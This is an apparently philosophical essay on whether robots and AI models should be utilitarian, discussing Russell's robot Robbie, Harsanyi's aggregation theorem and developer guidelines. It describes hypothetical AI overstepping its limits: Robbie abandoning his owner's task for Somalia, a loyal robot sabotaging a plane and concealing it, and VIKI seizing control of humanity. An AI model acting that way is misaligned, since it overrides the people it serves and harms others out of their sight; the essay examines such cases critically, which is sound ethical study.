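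Adams doubted that any purely utilitarian theory of motives is correct. An industrialist's greed may occasionally do more good than kindness would, yet it still seems a worse motive. This doubt applies less clearly to a machine without feelings, since its "motives" may just be whatever makes it behave as it does.

### Agents with no projects

Russell thinks people will certainly require robots to sacrifice their existence to save human lives, though they don't usually expect this of one another. If a robot has no welfare, it is hard to object to this requirement. Scheffler's prerogative lets agents give extra weight to their own interests, but a robot with nothing to gain would have to do the best it could for others, however large that weight was. Chappell's limit on burdens and Weber's ratio have the same result, because a robot without welfare bears no burdens. Rule-consequentialism also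 becomes stricter for machines if installing a demanding rule takes no more effort than installing an easy one, but that condition may not hold for machines that learn their behaviour from training.

Grau reaches a similar conclusion about integrity in *There Is No "I" in "Robot"* (2011), a discussion of the film *I, Robot*. A robot's creator largely determines whether it has projects and commitments that utilitarianism could threaten, so she can prevent the conflict Williams described by leaving them out. A robot built without them could take George's laboratory job without betraying anything, but it would still be developing chemical weapons, and George objected to the work itself as well as to his own part in it.

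These arguments all assume that the robot has no welfare. *Introduction to Artificial Consciousness* (2025) discusses the broader notion of a welfare subject, which is anything that can be made better or worse off. A welfare subject may not need to be conscious, since some philosophers also attach moral value to the satisfaction of desires or to sophisticated thought. If a robot is a welfare subject, the demandingness objection applies to it too. Anyone who thinks you may refuse the sixth trip into the mine would have to explain why a robot that would lose just as much may not.

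An engineer might avoid the problem by building a robot that has welfare but wants only to help. Grau thinks it could be immoral to create a moral robot with projects of its own and then require it to subordinate them to impartial calculation, and he takes this as a reason to withhold some human traits from robots. Other philosophers think using artificial people for menial work would be a new form of slavery. Petersen, in the collection *Robot Ethics*, believes that artificial people are possible but rejects this conclusion. A robot that wanted only to serve would feel no conflict, but Cholbi's worry about women whose upbringing taught them to put themselves last would apply to it in an extreme form, since its maker would have chosen all its preferences.

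Machines with welfare could also make act utilitarianism more demanding for people. Russell discusses Robert Nozick's "utility monster", an imaginary person with such intense experiences that giving him resources always adds more to total welfare than giving them to anyone else. Factories might produce machines like this. If each of a million machines gained 10 units of welfare from electricity that would give a person only 1, act utilitarianism would require people to give the machines their electricity.

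Jenkins and Purves (2016), in *A Dilemma for Moral Deliberation in AI*, argue that programming machines to make reliable moral decisions will be difficult whether or not the machines are conscious. Machines without minds like ours may lack the empathy that people rely on for moral decisions. Machines with richer intelligence might have it, but if they also had moral standing, creating them to do our bidding would be troubling.

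### The robot that leaves for Somalia

A robot that maximises aggregate welfare may leave its owner much worse off, even if the robot itself has nothing to lose. In Russell's example, Harriet comes home after working through lunch and asks her robot, Robbie, to make dinner. Robbie tells her that people in Somalia need help more urgently and that he is leaving now. Harriet may be proud of him, but she wonders why she spent so much money on a robot that left straight away.

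Act utilitarianism gives Harriet little ground for complaint, because if the people in Somalia need Robbie more than she does, she should have sent him herself. But as Kagan's reply to Heyd implies, she may have a duty to give Robbie up even if nobody is entitled to take him. A maximising robot would assume she has that duty and use her property to fulfil it.

Russell contrasts this robot with a loyal one, which considers only its owner's preferences. Harriet discovers that she has arranged to meet the secretary-general of the United Nations on the evening of her twentieth wedding anniversary. Loyal Robbie solves the problem by causing a computer malfunction that delays the secretary-general's plane. If Harriet cares about other people, he would never do this, because she would not want him to. If she doesn't, he might also steal for her, or keep her ice cream from melting rather than help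 a passer-by who has a heart attack.

Russell argues that making owners liable for what their robots do would not solve the problem, because a loyal robot would make sure nobody found out. He also expects laws to fall behind, since a clever machine would keep finding legal ways to benefit its owner while harming other people. In his review, *Russell's Human Compatible*, the economist Robin Hanson rejects the claim that loyal machines are unacceptable. Societies already depend on lawyers and accountants who work for their own clients, and manage this with laws and professional rules. But lawyers usually have a conscience and limited ingenuity, which Russell thinks is why people don't use most loopholes.

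Russell suggests a compromise between these designs, in which Robbie has some loyalty to Harriet, perhaps in proportion to what she paid for him. Suppose his evening at home is worth 3 units to her and his work in Somalia would be worth 300 to others. He stays home if he gives her welfare at least 100 times the weight of theirs. At a weight of 100, he would still stop for the passer-by, who might lose 1,000 units, while Harriet's melted ice cream is worth only 0.1. But if keeping both appointments is worth 5 units to Harriet and everyone else loses 200 from the delay, he will also delay the plane, because her 5 units count as 500. A weight large enough to keep Robbie at home therefore also lets him harm other people for Harriet's benefit, unless the engineer adds a constraint. Scheffler's prerogative had the same problem in the case of the rich uncle.

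Russell's practical objection to the utilitarian robot is that nobody would buy it, so nobody would build it, and it would do no good. Invented figures for three designs show why this matters to a utilitarian engineer.

| Design | Good done by each robot a day | Robots sold | Total a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always goes where it can do most good | 300 | 0 | 0 |
| Works for its owner but stops for emergencies | 5 | 1,000,000 | 5,000,000 |
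| The same, but works for strangers while its owner sleeps | 50 | 800,000 | 40,000,000 |

A robot that simply keeps to its owner's work can assure Harriet that it will stay, but a maximiser can't. A clever maximiser might stay at home because it saw that robots that leave are bad for sales, but Harriet would know that it was staying only for as long as this did the most good. The robots in the factory's final batch would have no future sales to protect, so they could all set off for Somalia.

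Governments could also pay Harriet for the use of her robot. If she loses 3 units and others gain 300, the gain should be more than enough to compensate her. Russell adds that robots could coordinate so that they don't all go to Somalia at once, in which case Robbie might not need to leave.

Programmers have already built an agent that raises this problem in a simple form. *Moral Rebel Agents* (2026) describes a "utilitarian" agent that watches for other victims it could rescue while carrying out its user's task. It may leave the task when this would improve overall utility, but it considers a detour only if its next step is a movement and it has room to carry someone else. An "amoral" agent stays on task even when it passes other victims. A user who sends a machine on a rescue mission will probably welcome the detours. But Harriet's robot leaves her for a purpose she didn't buy it for, and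 there will always be somebody in greater need than she is.

### Acting on someone else's reasons

Robbie would be justified in making dinner if he could act on Harriet's agent-relative reasons, but those reasons are hers, not his. Affluent has a reason to pay for her children's music lessons that a passer-by lacks. A robot that pays her bills also lacks that reason until she asks it to act for her.

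Once Affluent asks, the robot may not need a reason of its own. She could write the cheque to the music teacher herself, and telling a machine to write it is no different in kind. If she is permitted to favour her children, she can use the machine to do so. Her permissions also limit what the machine may do on her behalf. She may not steal to pay for the lessons, so she can't authorise a robot to steal for her.

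A prerogative also leaves her free to give the money away. A machine that automatically bought whatever was best for her family would take that choice from her, as a maximiser would by sending the money to the charity. When her choice isn't obvious, the machine should ask her. Most everyday errands don't need this much care, but a machine that manages someone's savings will often face decisions on which a selfish and a generous owner would disagree.

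A scene in *I, Robot* that Grau discusses is harder to settle. A robot is about to help the hero, Del Spooner, stop a machine that is taking control of humanity when Del shouts at it to save Susan Calvin, to whom he is attached. Del's attachment might excuse him if he saved Calvin himself, though he would be risking the fate of humanity. His attachment probably does not permit the robot to do the same. The robot is not attached to Calvin, and the people who would lose their freedom could ask why it should put Del's attachments before theirs.

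Loyal machines could also repeat Parfit's case of the parents on a large scale, since every owner might do worse if each machine put its own owner first. Machines may be better able than parents to avoid this if they can check one another's programs and commit to cooperating.

### Adding up preferences

Russell wants machines to satisfy human preferences without judging them. For decisions that affect many people, he draws on a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. Suppose that everyone's preferences, and those of an agent acting for them all, meet the usual conditions of rational choice. Suppose also that the agent is indifferent between two outcomes whenever everybody else is. Then the agent must rank outcomes by a weighted sum of individual utilities,

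$$U = a_1u_1 + a_2u_2 + \dots + a_nu_n.$$

Harsanyi further argued that an impersonal agent should make all the weights equal, but the theorem does not require this. A loyal robot that gives Harriet a weight of 1 and everyone else 0 also satisfies the conditions as stated, so the case for a utilitarian robot still depends on impartiality.

Equal weights are also difficult to maintain. The theorem assumes that everyone starts with the same beliefs. Russell gives an example in which they don't. Robbie is looking after two children, Alice, who wants to go to the cinema and expects rain, and Bob, who wants to go to the beach and expects sun. Both are happy if Robbie promises the cinema if it rains and the beach if it doesn't. If each child is 90 per cent confident, a rule of this kind multiplies Alice's weight by 0.9 and Bob's by 0.1 when it rains, so Alice then counts nine times as much as Bob.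 Whoever predicts the world better has more influence over what happens, although both children agreed to the rule in advance.

A sum of preferences can also differ from a sum of welfare, because people have preferences about each other. Let $w_A$ and $w_B$ be Alice's and Bob's own well-being, and suppose Bob cares about Alice half as much as about himself, while Alice cares only about herself. Following Russell's model, their utilities are $w_A$ and $w_B + 0.5w_A$, and the total is

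$$1.5w_A + w_B.$$

Robbie should therefore give Alice's well-being 1.5 times as much weight as Bob's, because Bob is nicer than she is. Russell says that Bob would not object, since he wants Alice to do well, and suggests that this seems less strange if Alice is Bob's newborn daughter. The weighting seems much less acceptable when it affects people whom nobody loves. Igor, the old man with no family, would count for less than a neighbour with many friends, and unlike Bob, he has not accepted a lower weight out of kindness. Aggregate welfare, as act utilitarians usually understand it, would count Igor equally, whereas a machine that maximised preferences would include people's partiality in a supposedly impartial total.

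### The case for maximisers

Supporters of utilitarian machines often point to the theory's clarity. Grau notes that a method based on calculation appeals to programmers, who need something a computer can carry out. According to *Macro Ethics Principles for Responsible AI Systems* (2022), one group of researchers has implemented act utilitarianism by assigning each action a weight $W$, so that an action $a$ is permissible only if $W(a) \geq W(b)$ for every alternative $b$. In *Consequentialism and Machine Ethics*, Della Foresta (2020) uses a scenario with autonomous vehicles to argue that consequentialism is the most plausible basis for a machine ethic, and raises conflicting duties as a problem for deontology.

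In *When Robots Should Do the Wrong Thing*, a chapter published by Oxford University Press, Brian Talbot, Ryan Jenkins and Duncan Purves argue that robots are not really moral agents, so a robot ethics ought to be consequentialist, according to The Philosophers' Magazine's *Robot Ethics 2.0*. If rocks in a landslide are going to fall on either one person or five, for example, everybody should hope that they fall on the one, and nobody thinks the rocks violate a moral constraint on killing. If a robot is no more a moral agent than the rocks are, that constraint does not apply to it either.

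Talbot, Jenkins and Purves add that humans, who are moral agents, might still not be permitted to create such robots. This matters because an engineer who programs a robot to kill one person to save five seems closer to someone who aims the landslide than to someone who watches it. She could answer that her program makes everyone safer. Suppose that in a city of 100,000 people, ordinary cars would kill 50 people a year, and cars that always minimise deaths would kill 10. Before anyone knows who will be in danger, each person's yearly risk falls from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 10,000, so everyone has reason to want the second kind. But similar arithmetic might support a lottery in which surgeons killed a few healthy people at random and used their organs to save many more. Most people would reject that lottery, so a lower risk for everyone can't be enough to justify a design.

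William Bauer's two-level machine would avoid much of this trouble, because it follows established moral rules in ordinary cases and uses a utility calculator mainly when the rules conflict. *Moral Challenges for Bauer’s Project of a Two-level Utilitarian AMA* (2022) criticises this design and a rival based on virtue, tracing their problems to the complex relations between human cognition and moral reasoning. A two-level Robbie would normally cook Harriet's dinner, because keeping agreements is one of his rules. But if he also has a rule about helping people in great need, the two rules conflict every evening, and he follows the calculator's result and leaves for Somalia. To keep him at home, the engineer would have to limit the rule about helping, much as Hooker had to limit his rule about preventing disasters.

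### What a maximiser would permit

Some critics object that utilitarianism permits too much. Their objection applies even if the machine has no life of its own, because it rests on the rights of the people the machine affects. In *I, Robot*, a central computer called VIKI decides that humanity is on course to destroy itself and uses its robots to take control. Grau observes that the film gives no reason to think VIKI has miscalculated. Viewers still side with the humans, and he suspects they do so because of the ordinary objection that utilitarianism conflicts with people's beliefs about justice and rights.

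Russell defends utilitarianism against the charge that it would allow surgeons to kill one person and use the organs to save five. He says no utilitarian would consider such a policy, because it would make life intolerably insecure for everyone. This reply works better for machines than for people, because a manufacturer could hardly hide a rule built into a million medical robots, whereas a lone surgeon might keep one murder secret. But the reply depends on people finding out, and it would not deter VIKI, who expects people to object and has the power to ignore them.

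Russell goes further and calls it incoherent to object to consequentialism by arguing that it would have undesirable consequences. That is correct, but the critics object that killing the patient would be wrong even if the consequences were good.

The theory of welfare also matters more when the maximiser is powerful. A human donor with a slightly mistaken theory gives to the wrong charity, but a machine that controlled much of the world could bring about the most extreme outcomes the theory implies. Russell quotes Stuart Armstrong's remark that machines maximising pleasure might "entomb everyone in concrete coffins on heroin drips". Brink's objective theory rules this out, since people in coffins have no self-determination. But if self-determination ranked strictly above everything else, a machine would let any number of people suffer pain to give one more person a project.

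An artificial agent could also increase total welfare by changing how many people exist. Ten billion people with 100 units of welfare each have a total of one trillion. Two hundred billion people with 6 units each have a total of 1.2 trillion, although their lives are far worse. Russell points out that machines with enough foresight may have to choose between policies that lead to populations of different sizes, and that Parfit worked on this problem for over thirty years without solving it.

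The same questions arise less visibly in reinforcement learning, where a system learns which actions bring the highest total reward and its designers decide what counts as a reward. *Expected Utilitarianism* (2020) notes that the resulting policy might count everyone's interests equally and ignore associative duties. An engineer who chose a reward for purely technical reasons could therefore unknowingly take a side in the dispute between Brink and his critics.

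### Trust in utilitarian advisers

A utilitarian engineer has to consider, among other consequences, whether people will be willing to rely on a machine. Myers and Everett (2025), in *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian and distrust utilitarian moral advisors*, examined this in four preregistered studies with 2,604 participants in total. They compared how people regarded moral advice from human and artificial advisers, and tested whether it mattered that the advice rested on utilitarian principles.

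Participants were more averse to moral advice from machines than from people. They trusted both human and artificial advisers less when the advice was utilitarian, and they expected machines to be utilitarian. Even participants who agreed with an artificial adviser's decision expected to disagree with it more often in future than with a human adviser. Everett's earlier work found a similar preference for friends and spouses who put their own families first.

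These findings don't show that the advice was bad. A utilitarian can use them to argue for a less utilitarian adviser, which might lead people to help others more, since an adviser nobody trusts does little good. But the studies measured reactions to advisers, and those reactions may change as people get used to such advisers. It would also be troubling to build a machine that gave popular advice while hiding the standard its makers used to choose that advice.

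### What developers ask of their models

Researchers can now write down a moral outlook as a document for a language model. *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) includes a "constitution for the consequentialist agent", which generally gives everyone's welfare equal consideration. The constitution also mentions variants in which values depend partly on the agent's perspective, allows the agent to rely on rules of thumb, and notes the worry that consequentialism demands too much. These qualifications would leave Robbie unsure whether to go.

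The companies that make widely used models have taken more definite positions on whether a model should act on its own initiative. The late-2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, restricted them to goals that follow from the document and from the instructions of the people they serve. Models were not to adopt other goals as ends in themselves or appoint themselves enforcers of morality.

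Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude, published in January 2026, asks Claude to weigh the costs and benefits of its actions for everyone affected. It also gives Claude a special responsibility not to cause harm itself, and places many limits on stepping in to prevent harms nobody has asked it to address. A few absolute prohibitions are also agent-relative. For example, Claude must never help anyone attack people with biological weapons, but that prohibition does not require it to do whatever would prevent the most attacks.

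These are constraints in the sense used in the debate about utilitarianism, but a company can adopt them without believing in constraints. A model often sees only a small part of a situation, and anyone who wants it to do something terrible can invent a story in which doing so would save thousands of lives. Many copies of a model also run at once, so they may all make the same mistake. A utilitarian could therefore write much the same rules, for the same reason that keeping promises did better than calculating in the example above.

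Anthropic also says it is uncertain whether Claude has moral status. *Introduction to Artificial Consciousness* recommends against building systems whose moral status is unclear, partly because they could mislead their users. Developers who build them anyway cannot simply assume, as Russell does of Robbie, that a machine has no claims of its own to weigh against people's demands. Under either company's document, Robbie would stay and cook dinner, and he could tell Harriet about Somalia if she asked where her money would do the most good.
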